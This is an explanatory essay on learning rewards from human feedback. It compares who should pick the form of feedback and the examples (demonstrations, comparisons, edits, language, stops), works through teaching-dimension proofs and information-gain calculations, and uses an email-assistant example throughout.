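# Who should choose the form of feedback, the learner or the teacher

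## Forms of feedback and who can choose them

People teach AI systems what they want by giving feedback. The person is the teacher and the AI system is the learner. The teacher can demonstrate the task, say which of two attempts is better, change an attempt, approve or reject it, or explain something in plain language. From this feedback, the learner usually infers a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and then looks for behaviour that scores well. Engineers train robots this way, and also chatbots, for which the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

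Either the learner or the teacher could choose the form of feedback. The learner keeps a record of what it is still unsure about, so it can ask for the feedback that would resolve the most uncertainty. The teacher knows what she means, and often knows whether it would be quicker to show it or say it. The better arrangement is whichever produces a system closer to what the teacher wants for each hour she spends teaching.

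### One task taught four ways

Suppose an assistant is learning how its user answers email, and a colleague writes to ask whether a meeting can move. The user can write the reply herself for the assistant to learn from, pick the better of two drafts, or edit a single draft by deleting the opening pleasantries and the second paragraph. She can also state a rule, such as "don't apologise for rescheduling with people on my own team."

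Writing the reply is a form of demonstration, in which the teacher performs the task or writes the wanted output for the learner to copy or infer from. She has to be able to do the task and then spend the effort to do it. The learner can infer a lot from her reply, because she chose it over every other reply she might have written. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, generalize this observation by treating every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options. What the learner can conclude depends on the set. If *r* is the reward function and the teacher chooses perfectly, a demonstration implies that *r*(what she did) ≥ *r*(what she could have done) for each alternative. A fallible teacher picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward), where β measures how reliably she picks the best. But nobody lists the alternatives, so the learner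 has to guess them. If the teacher never thought of using bullet points, a reply without them is no evidence that she dislikes them.

Picking between drafts is a comparison, in which the teacher says which of two or more behaviours is better. The options are on the screen, so she only has to read and judge them. The learner gets a single inequality and learns nothing about what the drafts have in common. If both drafts contain an apology, her choice doesn't show whether she wanted one.

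Editing a draft is a correction, in which the teacher changes a behaviour that the learner has produced. She needs enough skill to improve the draft, but not enough to write one from scratch. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learner can interpret the same edit in three ways. It can treat the edited text as a demonstration, treat it as preferable to the original, or ignore the wording and try to reduce the amount of editing needed. The choice matters when the user fixes only the worst sentence, because the result is better than the draft but still a poor example to imitate. The learner also has to work out what the edit was about. *DoubleAgents* (2025), an assistant that drafts outreach emails, first checks whether an edit concerns style or content. A change from "Best regards" to "Thanks" should carry over to future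 emails, but a changed date should not.

The rule about apologies is language feedback, which covers instructions, explanations, critiques and answers in ordinary words. One sentence can apply to a thousand emails, provided the teacher knows the rule and can put it into words, and often she can't. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight people write 24 delicate emails with AI tools. One described spending twenty minutes thinking about nuances before writing anything. Others typed "polite" or "casual" and got drafts that missed what they meant. People could see that a draft was wrong without being able to say why. Yet one of them replaced the same stock greeting every time, a preference that is easy to state as a rule but that the tools had no way of keeping. The best form of feedback can therefore differ between two preferences in the same email. This supports letting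 the user choose the form, but it equally supports having the assistant notice a repeated edit and ask about it.

Feedback in language also takes several forms. In the experiment behind *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one taught the other through written messages, in whatever words they liked. Teachers evaluated what the learner had just done in 63% of episodes, described what was desirable in 34%, and gave plain commands in only 6%. They used mostly description at first and moved to evaluation as scores improved.

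A fifth form of feedback is approval or rejection, such as giving a thumbs-up or pressing a robot's off switch. It often takes the least effort but conveys little information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends emergency stops only as a supplement to other forms, and notes that people find it hard to stay consistent when they judge a single item without a comparison.

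The most informative form of feedback depends on how much feedback the learner gets. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how many candidate reward functions each kind of feedback ruled out in a small simulated world. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, ahead of corrections, demonstrations and stops, because comparisons can rank any behaviour against any other.

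### Three decisions that look like one

"Who chooses the feedback" runs together three decisions: when the teacher gives feedback, which case it concerns, and what form it takes. Each can lie with the learner, with the teacher, with both, or with the designer who fixed the procedure before either of them arrived. For the email assistant:

| Decision | Learner chooses | Teacher chooses | Both choose | Designer chose |
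|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | It asks when it is unsure | She comments when a draft annoys her | It asks, and she can also speak up unasked | A box pops up after every tenth email |
| Which case | It picks the draft to ask about | She picks the draft to comment on | It shortlists five drafts and she picks one | A random draw picks the draft |
| What form | It asks for a rewrite one day and a comparison the next | She edits, or states a rule, as she likes | It suggests a form and she may use another | The screen has only thumbs up and thumbs down |

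*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proactive feedback, which the person volunteers, from reactive feedback, which answers a request. A user's silence about a draft can count as mild approval if she is free to comment at any moment, but it is not evidence either way if she comments only when asked.

The form of feedback can also determine who picks the case, even if no one intends it to. In the robot-teaching method of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the robot is passive while a person gives demonstrations, but it then chooses the pairs that the person compares. An experiment that tests demonstrations against comparisons may therefore measure partly the effect of the form and partly the effect of who picked the case.

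The system's designer can also choose the form of feedback. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several forms at once, fixed the quantities in advance for its grid worlds: 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration. Neither the learner nor the teacher could trade ten ratings for a second demonstration. RLHF for language models mostly works this way too. Developers settled on comparisons of two outputs, which Metz and colleagues call a very limited way to give feedback. Even when a system selects which two outputs to show, the developers have already chosen the form.

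Most research is about choosing which case to ask about, and much less is about choosing the form of feedback. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, already observed that most work assumed one kind of query, an unlabelled case for a person to label. The 2023 survey of RLHF has a table of some twenty methods for selecting queries and only a few paragraphs on selecting the form. Later work has narrowed the gap only a little. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, still found only a few empirical studies of how the forms differ. Larian and colleagues report that work combining forms is mainly about how a learner should interpret them, with little on how a teacher should choose among them. A result showing that learners pick good cases is therefore weak evidence that they would pick good forms, though people do infer one from the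 other.

### Active learning, machine teaching and mixed initiative

In active learning, the learner selects the cases or questions that go to the teacher. The usual cycle, as Settles describes it, starts with a handful of labelled cases. The learner trains on them, picks the unlabelled case whose label seems most useful (often the one it is least certain about), asks a person to label it, adds the answer to the training set and repeats the process. In his example, a program learns to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 answers, it was 81% accurate when it had picked the posts itself and 73% accurate when they had been picked at random. Educators use "active learning" to mean something different, a family of classroom techniques.

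Machine teaching turns this around: a teacher who knows the goal selects the examples with a particular learner in mind. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the teacher's problem as choosing a set of examples *D* to minimise

TeachingRisk(θ) + η · TeachingCost(*D*),

where θ is whatever the learner ends up believing after training on *D*, and η sets how much the teacher minds the cost. (The size of the smallest set that conveys the target exactly is the teaching dimension.) The phrase about a particular learner matters. To teach the slope of a line through the origin to a program that fits by ordinary least squares, one point on the line is enough. A program that shrinks its estimates towards zero would learn too flat a slope from that point, so the teacher has to put the point slightly off the line to compensate. Few people who want their email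 answered know that sort of thing about their assistant. Zhu and colleagues grant that human teachers may fall short of the ideal, and suggest that the learner could coach them, since it knows what a good set of examples looks like even when it doesn't know the goal. They add that people can teach with comparisons and rules as well as labelled examples, if the learner is equipped to accept them.

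In mixed initiative, both the learner and the teacher can choose what comes next. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews systems that learn to outline objects in images. The system may propose a view, the person decides which errors in it to mark, and either may move on to another part of the image. When the person overrides the system and goes elsewhere, her choice is a clue to what she cares about, and Sporring argues that the software has to log it or else account for the missing information. A teacher who only answers questions may also steer the learning. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and Daee, 2018) studies a learner that picks every question and a teacher who plans her answers according to where they will lead the learner. Learning improved when the teacher planned, and also when the learner had a model of a teacher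 who plans.

### What "better aligned per hour" requires

The phrase needs two measurements. One is how well what the learner does agrees with what the teacher wants, on cases not used in the teaching. For the email assistant, a natural measure from Misra and colleagues is the edit distance between the draft and the version the user settles on, added up over new emails. It is convenient but imperfect, because a tired user may accept a mediocre draft, and changing "can" to "cannot" is a tiny edit that fixes a serious mistake. The test cases should be new because the method that gives better results during teaching may not produce the better learner. Sporring cites a study in which five people outlined clusters of cells with two tools, at the same average speed of 0.7 seconds per object. One tool gave the better outlines during the session (0.76 against 0.72 on an accuracy score), but the other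 gave the better model for later images (0.51 against 0.42).

The other measurement is effort, meaning the teacher's time and, where researchers record it, the mental demand. Many papers count pieces of feedback instead. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) counts one rating of one behaviour and one comparison of two behaviours equally against its feedback budget. Its feedback came from a simulated teacher, a program that answers in place of a person, so there was no human time to measure. When people give the feedback, some forms can take much longer than others. Settles reports that labelling the words in one minute of speech can take ten minutes, and labelling the individual sounds nearly seven hours.

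An invented example shows how counting time instead of labels can reverse a ranking, even when the learner stays the same. Suppose the user writes 20 replies at three minutes each, and the assistant then produces drafts she would send unchanged for 70 of every 100 new emails. Suppose that 20 comparisons, at half a minute each, bring it only to 55. Writing does better for the same number of labels, but it took an hour and comparing took ten minutes. If she spends the other fifty minutes on 100 more comparisons and the assistant reaches 80, comparing does better for the same amount of time. But if the emails are so long that reading two drafts properly takes three minutes, she can make only 20 comparisons in an hour, the assistant stays at 55, and writing does better again.

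Measuring feedback in minutes also has problems, mainly in deciding when to start and stop timing. In one case that Sporring describes, a physician outlined 933 hearts in medical scans while a model trained on the corrections. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 by hand, but that average excludes the slower hearts on which the model learned. Stopping too early can also hide savings. In a test with 16 people, Yao and colleagues found that setting up an email took 58.5% less time once users could reuse preferences they had already taught the system. A trial of one email each would have missed this saving. Their system also cut reported mental load by 24.5% compared with a standard chat interface, which timing alone would not have shown.

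## What has been proved about who should pick the examples

Most proofs about who should choose deal with a narrow version of the question, in which the form of feedback is fixed. The learner gets examples, each labelled yes or no, and either the learner or the teacher picks them. The proofs also count the examples used rather than the time taken. Within those limits, a perfect teacher never needs more examples than a learner that picks its own, and sometimes needs far fewer. A poor teacher can go on giving examples forever without conveying what she wants.

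### Finding a threshold

Suppose the email assistant has to learn how long a reply its user will accept. Length is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The user accepts every reply shorter than some threshold θ and rejects the rest, and the assistant has to find θ to within ε = 0.001.

If the examples arrive at random, the learner knows only that θ lies between the longest accepted reply and the shortest rejected one. With *n* examples spread over the scale, neighbouring examples are about 1/*n* apart, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples, or about a thousand. Ten times the precision would take ten times as many examples.

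A learner that picks its own examples can halve the range that could contain θ with each question. It first asks about a reply of length 0.5. If that is too long, θ is in the lower half, so it asks about 0.25 next. After ten answers the remaining range is 1/1,024 of the scale, which is within the tolerance. The number of questions grows as log₂(1/ε), so ten times the precision takes only three or four more questions.

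A perfect teacher needs two examples to teach the threshold θ to within ε. She accepts a reply of length θ − ε and rejects one of length θ + ε, so any threshold that fits both examples is off by at most ε. Two examples are enough however small ε is, because the teacher already knows θ and doesn't have to search for it.

### Finding a small target

Halving works because the learner knows from each answer which way to go. Now suppose the user dislikes curt replies as well, and accepts only lengths inside a band 0.01 wide. When she rejects a reply of length 0.5, the learner can't tell whether it was too long or too short. It has to try 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the eighths, and so on until she accepts one. In *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016) give an upper bound of 2/max(width, ε) questions for this search, which is 200 here. (The bound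 is loose, since a grid of 127 points is already fine enough to hit a band this wide.) Once the learner has one acceptable length, it can find both edges by halving, which takes at most 2 log₂(2/ε), or 22, more questions. The total is up to 222, while a perfect teacher needs four examples, one on either side of each edge.

Blind search gets much worse as the number of features grows. If the target is a box in *d* dimensions, the bound becomes 2/width^*d*, so a box with sides of 0.1 in four dimensions can take 20,000 questions. Choosing questions more cleverly wouldn't help much, because the learner has nothing to guide its search until it finds one acceptable case. Its accuracy score may not reveal the problem, since an assistant that rejected every length would agree with the user on 99% of the scale but never write a reply she would send.

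### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave a general measure of how many examples a perfect teacher needs. Take a set *C* of rules, any of which might be the target. A teaching set for a rule *c* is a collection of labelled examples that *c* fits and no other rule in *C* fits. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

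TD(*C*) = max over *c* in *C* of min { |*T*| : *T* is a teaching set for *c* }.

No finite set of examples can single out one point on a continuous scale, so Suh and colleagues relax the definition and allow other rules to remain consistent with the examples if they are within ε of the target. The teaching dimension is then 2 for the threshold and 4 for the band.

Goldman and Kearns require a teaching set to work for any learner that sticks to rules consistent with the examples. Otherwise the teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing on a code in which an example at 0.437 means that the threshold is 0.437. Later researchers have looked for conventions that need fewer examples but still prevent such codes. *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2025) describes one of these conventions, non-clashing teaching, as the most efficient that meets the standard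 criterion against collusion.

The proof that the teaching dimension never exceeds the number of questions an active learner needs is short:

1. Let the learner ask questions until every rule that still fits the answers is within the tolerance of the target. Call the number of questions AL.
2. Those questions and their answers are now a teaching set, because they meet the definition of one.
3. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set, so it can't be larger than AL.

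A teacher with no better idea could therefore read out the questions the learner would have asked, along with the answers. (AL includes the questions that the learner needs in order to be sure. It may hit on a good rule earlier without being able to tell.)

How many examples a perfect teacher saves depends on the kind of rule being taught. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) calculated this for rules that require some combination of six yes-or-no features, such as "from my manager, marked urgent and without an attachment". A perfect teacher can convey any such rule with at most 7 examples, while a learner that picks its own needs between 10 and 64. A learner given random examples needs 96 just to have a 95% chance of reaching a rule that is wrong no more than a tenth of the time.

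Sometimes a teacher needs as many examples as a learner who picks its own. Goldman and Kearns describe a set of rules in which one rule accepts every case and each of the others accepts every case but one. Suppose a user wants the assistant to answer all 1,000 of her contacts on the same day, but the assistant thinks one contact might be an exception. She has to give 1,000 examples to rule out every exception, and a learner choosing its own examples would have to ask about all 1,000. If there were an exception, a single example would convey it. She could also write "no exceptions", but these proofs don't cover that. Suh and colleagues restrict the teacher to examples and labels, and leave richer kinds of feedback to future work.

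### Poor teachers, and letting both sides pick

Everything so far assumes that the teacher picks well. Suppose θ is 0.6, and the teacher shows the learner replies of length 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and so on, and correctly labels them all too long. The learner could have worked out every label after the first for itself. However many examples she gives, it can't rule out any threshold between 0 and 0.6, because she never shows it a shorter reply. A teacher can also stop too early because she thinks she has finished, as many people did in an experiment by Suh and colleagues.

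Their remedy is to let the teacher go first and present at most TD examples. The learner then asks its own questions, building on her examples, until it reaches the required precision. If she has already given a perfect teaching set, it asks nothing.

Suh and colleagues prove a bound for each of three kinds of teacher. A perfect teacher needs TD examples. A "seed" teacher falls short of that but gives at least one acceptable example from each separate region of acceptable cases, which spares the learner its blind search, so the total is at most TD + AL − (blind search). A naive teacher labels correctly but may pick only useless examples, and the total is then at most TD + AL. Since TD is never larger than AL, this is at most twice what the learner would have needed alone. For the band of reply lengths, the worst cases are:

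| Who picks | Perfect teacher | Seed teacher | Naive teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner only | 222 | 222 | 222 |
| Teacher only | 4 | no limit | no limit |
| Teacher, then learner | 4 | 26 | 226 |

Letting the teacher go first risks wasting four examples but can save 218. Even an imperfect teacher can provide most of that saving. If she gives one reply of an acceptable length, it replaces up to 200 questions, and if she then stops, the total is only 23. However, someone must know the teaching dimension in advance to know when to cut the teacher off. That number is easy to find for a band of lengths, but nobody knows it for most of what people want from an assistant.

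### When the choice of example is itself a clue

Goldman and Kearns let the learner draw conclusions only from the labels. But if a helpful teacher picks the examples, her choice of examples is also evidence. *Teaching Versus Active Learning* (Yang and Shafto, 2017) models a learner that uses this evidence.

The task is to work out which of two concepts a hidden pattern came from. Each pattern has four squares, two black and two white, so there are six patterns, and some can belong to both concepts. The learner sees one square at a time. In one version, the learner picks the square with the highest information gain, which is the one expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. In the other, a teacher who knows the right concept picks the square, and the learner takes into account that the teacher is trying to help.

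In one example, the hidden pattern belongs to both concepts, so a learner working alone uncovers all four squares and still has to guess which concept it came from. A learner with a teacher knows the answer at the second square. The teacher would have uncovered the bottom-right square if the pattern had come from one concept and a different square if it had come from the other, so the learner can identify the concept from the teacher's choice alone.

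When the learner and teacher had the same concepts in mind, teaching was never worse than letting the learner explore. Teaching had no advantage when the concepts had no patterns in common, and its advantage was largest, at 30%, when they shared three patterns.

That advantage quickly disappears if the two parties don't read the choice in the same way. Yang and Shafto moved patterns in and out of one party's concepts, without telling the other, and ran the model again. When the teacher had the wrong concepts, the learner did roughly 10 to 20% worse during learning than it would have alone, and up to about 10% worse at the end. When the learner had the wrong concepts, being taught and exploring alone worked about equally well on average, but in extreme cases the taught learner scored 0% where the exploring one scored over 80%. The second result matters more for someone teaching an assistant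 what she wants, because her own idea of what she wants is the standard, and the assistant is the one that may have the wrong concepts.

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, found something similar when programs taught people. Each program revealed one labelled example per category on a grid, and the 480 pupils had to label the rest. Pupils did better when the program's labels were more accurate, and also when its layout of the items was closer to their own. A program with 40% of its labels wrong but a closely matching layout taught about as well as an error-free program with a poorly matching one. The pattern was less clear when the categories ran in columns, which few pupils seemed to expect.

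Yang and Shafto also conclude that it is better for the learner to explore before being taught. When the teacher and learner share the same concepts, the teacher's advantage appears only after the first square, because before anything is visible they both tend to want the same one. When their concepts differ, the teacher's choices do harm from the first square. Letting the learner start therefore loses almost nothing if the concepts match and avoids some of the harm if they don't. Yang and Shafto inferred this from separate simulations of teaching and exploring, though they cite classroom studies of mathematics that support the same conclusion.

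Suh and colleagues recommend the opposite order. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the better order depends on whether the learner can find anything the teacher wants without help, and the tasks differ in this. In Yang and Shafto's task, the learner gets some information from any square, so it can make a useful start alone. In the band problem, the learner may ask 100 questions and learn only where the band isn't, when a single example from the teacher would have made those questions unnecessary.

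### Adding a contrasting example

The learner and teacher can also both pick in the same round. In *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021), the learner asks about a case of its choice, and the teacher answers and adds a contrasting example, such as a similar case with the opposite label. In one run, the learner asks about a picture of a weevil. The teacher labels it and adds a picture of a wasp whose body is about the same size but whose head is larger and a different colour, which shows the learner what to look at.

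If the teacher is perfect and may add any example she likes, the total number of examples is at most twice the teaching dimension (TD). She gives one example from her teaching set each round, so the set is complete after TD rounds, and by then the learner has asked at most TD questions of its own. For the band, the total is at most 8 examples. An active learner on its own can need up to log |*H*| times the teaching dimension, where |*H*| is the number of candidate rules.

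But a perfect teacher has to anticipate how each example will change the learner's later questions, which quickly becomes impossible to compute. A natural shortcut is to add whichever example rules out the most candidates now. Wang and colleagues prove that this greedy teacher can need on the order of √|*H*| times as many examples as a perfect one. In some cases the learner would have done better with no teacher. This also happened in their simulations when the teacher could add only images from the 1% most similar or most different to the one the learner had asked about. The learner usually did worse than on its own, because the extra image gave it little new information. When the greedy teacher could add any image, it helped every time.

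A contrasting example helps far more if the learner knows how the teacher chose it. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) models a learner who knows that the teacher will always give the closest case with the opposite label. One question is then enough to find a threshold, because the closest opposite case to any length is the threshold itself. Two questions are enough for the band, one at each end of the scale. Nearly all of the reduction in questions depends on the teacher giving the closest case. If the teacher may give any opposite case within a certain distance, finding the threshold again takes about log(1/ε) questions, as it does without contrasting examples.

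An edit can be a contrasting example of this kind, provided the user changes only enough to make the draft acceptable. People don't reliably edit that way. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply of length 0.9, and the user would accept anything under 0.6 but cuts it to 0.4. A learner that assumes the edit was minimal will put the threshold at 0.4 and write replies that are shorter than necessary.

Even with a teacher who follows the rule exactly, the benefit depends on how the learner measures closeness. Mansouri and colleagues consider rules of the form "a reply must have all of these features", with *m* features to choose from. A learner that asks about one case at a time needs *m* questions. If the teacher answers with the closest contrast, the learner needs only one. It asks about a reply with none of the features, and the closest acceptable reply has exactly the required ones. They then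 add a feature that reverses every label. Changing that feature is always a closest contrast, but it gives no information about the other features, so the learner again needs *m* questions.

### Dropping the assumptions

The most important assumption is that the teacher knows the target. The user has to know θ to within 0.001 to give the two perfect examples for the threshold, but she can answer the learner's questions just by judging each reply when she sees it. If she knows θ only to within 0.05, the best two examples she can safely give leave a range of 0.1, and the learner needs seven more questions to halve that down to 0.001. The total is nine, against ten if the learner had done all the picking. For the band, however, she can save the learner up to 200 questions by producing one reply she likes, without knowing where the edges are.

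The perfect teacher also has to know what the learner already believes. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, drop this assumption for a teacher who gives comparisons. A learner that picks its own comparison doesn't know which way the answer will go. It can at best split its remaining candidates in half, so it gains at most one bit per round on average. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a comparison that removes three quarters of the candidates, which gives the learner two bits. But if the teacher doesn't know everything the learner has learned, she may spend a round on something it already knows. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that she loses at most as many bits this way as the learner has gained without her knowledge.

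Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers who took turns and couldn't see one another's lessons. To reach a fixed level of agreement with the true reward function, the learner needed about 1.6 rounds per feature when it picked the comparisons and 0.8 when the teachers knew exactly what it believed. It needed 1.1 when the teachers' knowledge of its beliefs was out of date, so they kept much of their advantage. The learner needed only 0.95 when it began each turn by correcting what that teacher wrongly believed about it. A general summary of its beliefs didn't help once there were 20 or more features. In a study with 101 people, the targeted corrections slightly improved the final result. These people also answered comparisons that the learner picked, but Mirenzi and Admoni don't report the results, so the study doesn't show whether real teachers pick better than the learner.

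*Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner reasons correctly. A language model, for example, may misjudge whether a rule fits an example. A learner that discards a rule at the first apparent mismatch can lose the right one, so the learner in the paper instead chooses the rule that seems to fit most often. The teacher should then avoid examples that the learner finds hard to check. The paper's smallest case has two rules and two examples, either of which would be enough for a learner that made no mistakes. The learner misjudges one example 20% of the time and the other 10%. A teacher who uses only the harder example succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Using only the easier one raises the probability to 0.81, and using both raises it to 0.89.

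The researchers tried this by asking GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which of five primes divides a given number. It picked the wrong prime less than 10% of the time with numbers that were easy for it to check, but often more than 50% of the time with others. Stronger models make almost no mistakes on this task, so the size of the effect won't carry over to them. The researchers also had to run each check 20 times to list the easy numbers, and someone teaching an assistant has no such list.

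Telle and colleagues also prove that finding the best teaching set is hard even for a teacher who knows everything about the learner. In general, no known method is much better than trying every combination of examples, and there are about 41 billion ways to pick 4 examples out of 1,000. A small teaching dimension means that a short lesson exists, but a person may have no practical way to find it.

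Wrong labels hurt both arrangements, but they hurt a long series of questions more. Suppose each label has a 4% chance of being wrong, about the rate at which people in Suh and colleagues' experiment mislabelled the items a program picked. The answers to ten halving questions are then all correct only about two-thirds of the time, and an early mistake permanently sends the learner into the wrong half. A teacher's two examples are both labelled correctly 92% of the time. Repeating questions can correct random mistakes, but it doesn't help if none of the rules the learner is considering fits everything the teacher wants. If the best of those rules is wrong on a fraction ν of cases, the number of questions can grow in proportion to (ν/ε)². With ν at 4% and ε at 0.001, that factor alone is 1,600.

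The last assumption is that every example takes the same effort. Suh and colleagues point out that thinking up an example takes more effort than labelling one, and people in their experiment labelled about six times as fast when the program picked the examples. If one example from the teacher takes as much effort as six answers, perfect teaching takes more effort than answering the learner's questions on the threshold, where the teacher's two examples are equivalent to 12 answers and the learner needs only 10. On the band, perfect teaching still takes less effort, the equivalent of 24 answers against as many as 222. A user who gives one acceptable reply there and then answers the learner's questions does the equivalent of 28 answers, nearly as few as the perfect teacher, and doesn't have to know where the edges are.

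## Models of choosing the form, tested on simulated teachers

Counting examples worked in the proofs because every example gave the learner the same kind of answer. If the teacher can also rewrite a reply, edit it or state a rule, the learner needs a common scale for comparing, say, a rewritten reply with a thumbs down. Jeon and colleagues provide one by treating every piece of feedback as a choice. A learner can use their model to work out which form of feedback to ask for. The model also gives a reason to let the teacher decide, because her choice of form is evidence of what she wants. Most simulations have tested only the case where the learner chooses.

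### One formula for every form

Suppose the teacher gives feedback *c*, which she picked from a set of options *C*. Each option stands for some behaviour by the learner, written ψ(*c*). If *r* is the reward function she has in mind, the probability that she gives this feedback is

*P*(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c′*))),

where the sum runs over every option *c′* in *C*, and β is her reliability. (If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.) Say that one draft is worth 2 to her and another is worth 1. With β at 1 she picks the better draft 73% of the time, and with β at 3 she picks it 95% of the time. Only β times the difference in value matters, so the same person makes more mistakes when the drafts are nearly as good as each other.

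Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential from a weak assumption, that the teacher's choice is on average within some margin ε of the best. The exponential is the most spread out of the many probability distributions that fit this assumption, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β.

The mapping ψ puts different forms of feedback on one scale by translating each into behaviours. The options in a comparison are already behaviours, so ψ leaves them unchanged. Pressing a robot's off switch stands for whatever the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and leaving the switch alone stands for the rest of the planned route. The learner can treat a press as a comparison between those two. An instruction stands for all the behaviours that comply with it, each equally likely. The learner also has to consider what else the teacher could have said.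 A robot told to keep out of the water could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have told it to.

After each piece of feedback, the learner multiplies its belief in each candidate reward function by the probability that a teacher with that reward function would have given that feedback, then rescales the beliefs to sum to one. This works with any mixture of forms. In one example, Jeon and colleagues taught a simulated robot arm to balance efficiency against distance from a person and a table, starting with 1,371 candidate weightings of the three. They first gave it a rough reward function, written by hand for two training scenes. This left many candidates that behaved well in those scenes but badly in two new ones. One improved path and one comparison then ruled out every candidate that misbehaved.

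### Choosing the form by information gain

Before asking, the learner can calculate how much it expects to learn from each form. For form *i* with options *C*ᵢ, the information gain is

*IG*(*i*) = E[ log₂ ( *P*(*c* | *r*, *C*ᵢ) / *P*(*c* | *C*ᵢ) ) ].

The numerator is the probability of the feedback if *r* is right, and the denominator is its probability averaged over every *r* the learner still considers possible. The expectation E is taken over the learner's current beliefs about *r* and over the feedback that a teacher with each *r* would give. The learner asks for the form with the highest value. Jeon and colleagues note that the choice can also account for the effort each form requires of the teacher. The obvious way to do that is to divide the bits of information by the minutes the teacher spends.

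Here is an example with invented figures. A demonstration takes the user 60 seconds. The first one gives the assistant 6 bits, but later ones mostly repeat what it knows and give 0.5 bits each. A comparison takes 10 seconds, and she picks the wrong draft 10% of the time. If the assistant considers both answers equally likely, a perfectly reliable answer would give 1 bit. Her mistakes reduce this to

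1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.53 bits.

Six comparisons fit into a minute, so comparing gives about 3.2 bits per minute. The first demonstration gives 6 and the next gives 0.5, so the assistant should ask for one demonstration and then switch to comparisons. If the bits simply add up, three minutes of teaching give:

| How the user spends three minutes | Bits |
|---|---|
| Three demonstrations | 7.0 |
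| 18 comparisons | 9.6 |
| One demonstration, then 12 comparisons | 12.4 |

A learner that compared bits per request would also switch here, because 0.5 is less than 0.53. But if the value of successive demonstrations fell gradually, from 6 bits to 3, 1.5 and 0.75, that learner would request all four, even though comparisons would be a better use of the user's time after the first.

The answer also depends on figures that the learner has to guess. If the user picks the wrong draft 25% of the time, a comparison gives only 0.19 bits, or 1.1 bits per minute. If the drafts are long and she needs a minute to read both, comparisons give 0.53 bits per minute, about the same as a repeated demonstration.

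Information gain already discourages some questions that the user would find hard. It equals the assistant's uncertainty about the user's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew exactly what she wanted. Suppose the assistant shows her two drafts that differ by a comma. Neither of them can predict which one she'll pick, so the two uncertainties cancel and the question yields almost no information. *Asking Easy Questions* (2020), by Landolfi, Losey, Sadigh and their co-authors, used this property to have robots pick comparisons that people could answer easily and decide when further questions were no longer worth asking. Earlier methods selected only for questions whose answers the robot couldn't predict.

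### What the teacher reveals by choosing

When a teacher can choose between forms, the learner can apply the same reasoning to her choice. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice. If *U*ᵢ(*r*) is the reward that she can expect from using form *i* when *r* is what she wants, she picks form *i* with probability

*P*(form *i* | *r*) = exp(β₀ · *U*ᵢ(*r*)) / Σ exp(β₀ · *U*ⱼ(*r*)),

where the sum runs over the forms on offer. β₀ measures how reliably she picks the best form, as distinct from how well she carries it out. A person may know that pushing a heavy robot arm is the right thing to do and still push it clumsily.

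Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can either receive a correction or be switched off. Suppose it has to cross a floor on which some tiles are lava, and it gives equal odds to lava being harmful or harmless. It is heading the wrong way, so the teacher will intervene in either case. Switching it off is worth 0. Every correction she could make sends it to the goal across the lava, which is worth +1 if lava is harmless and −1 if it is harmful. Let β₀ be 2. She switches it off with probability

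1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 if lava is harmful, and
1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12 if it is harmless.

If she switches it off, the robot's belief that lava is harmful should rise from 0.50 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. If the robot had asked her to use the switch, she would have pressed it whether or not lava was harmful, so the robot's belief would have stayed at 0.50.

That change in belief gives the learner 0.47 bits, nearly as much as the comparison in the email example, and takes the teacher no extra time. A learner that dictates the form loses those bits, so the form it picks has to be at least 0.47 bits more informative than the one she would have picked. The email assistant could use the same kind of clue. If the user normally edits drafts but deletes one and starts again, she probably thought it was too poor to fix.

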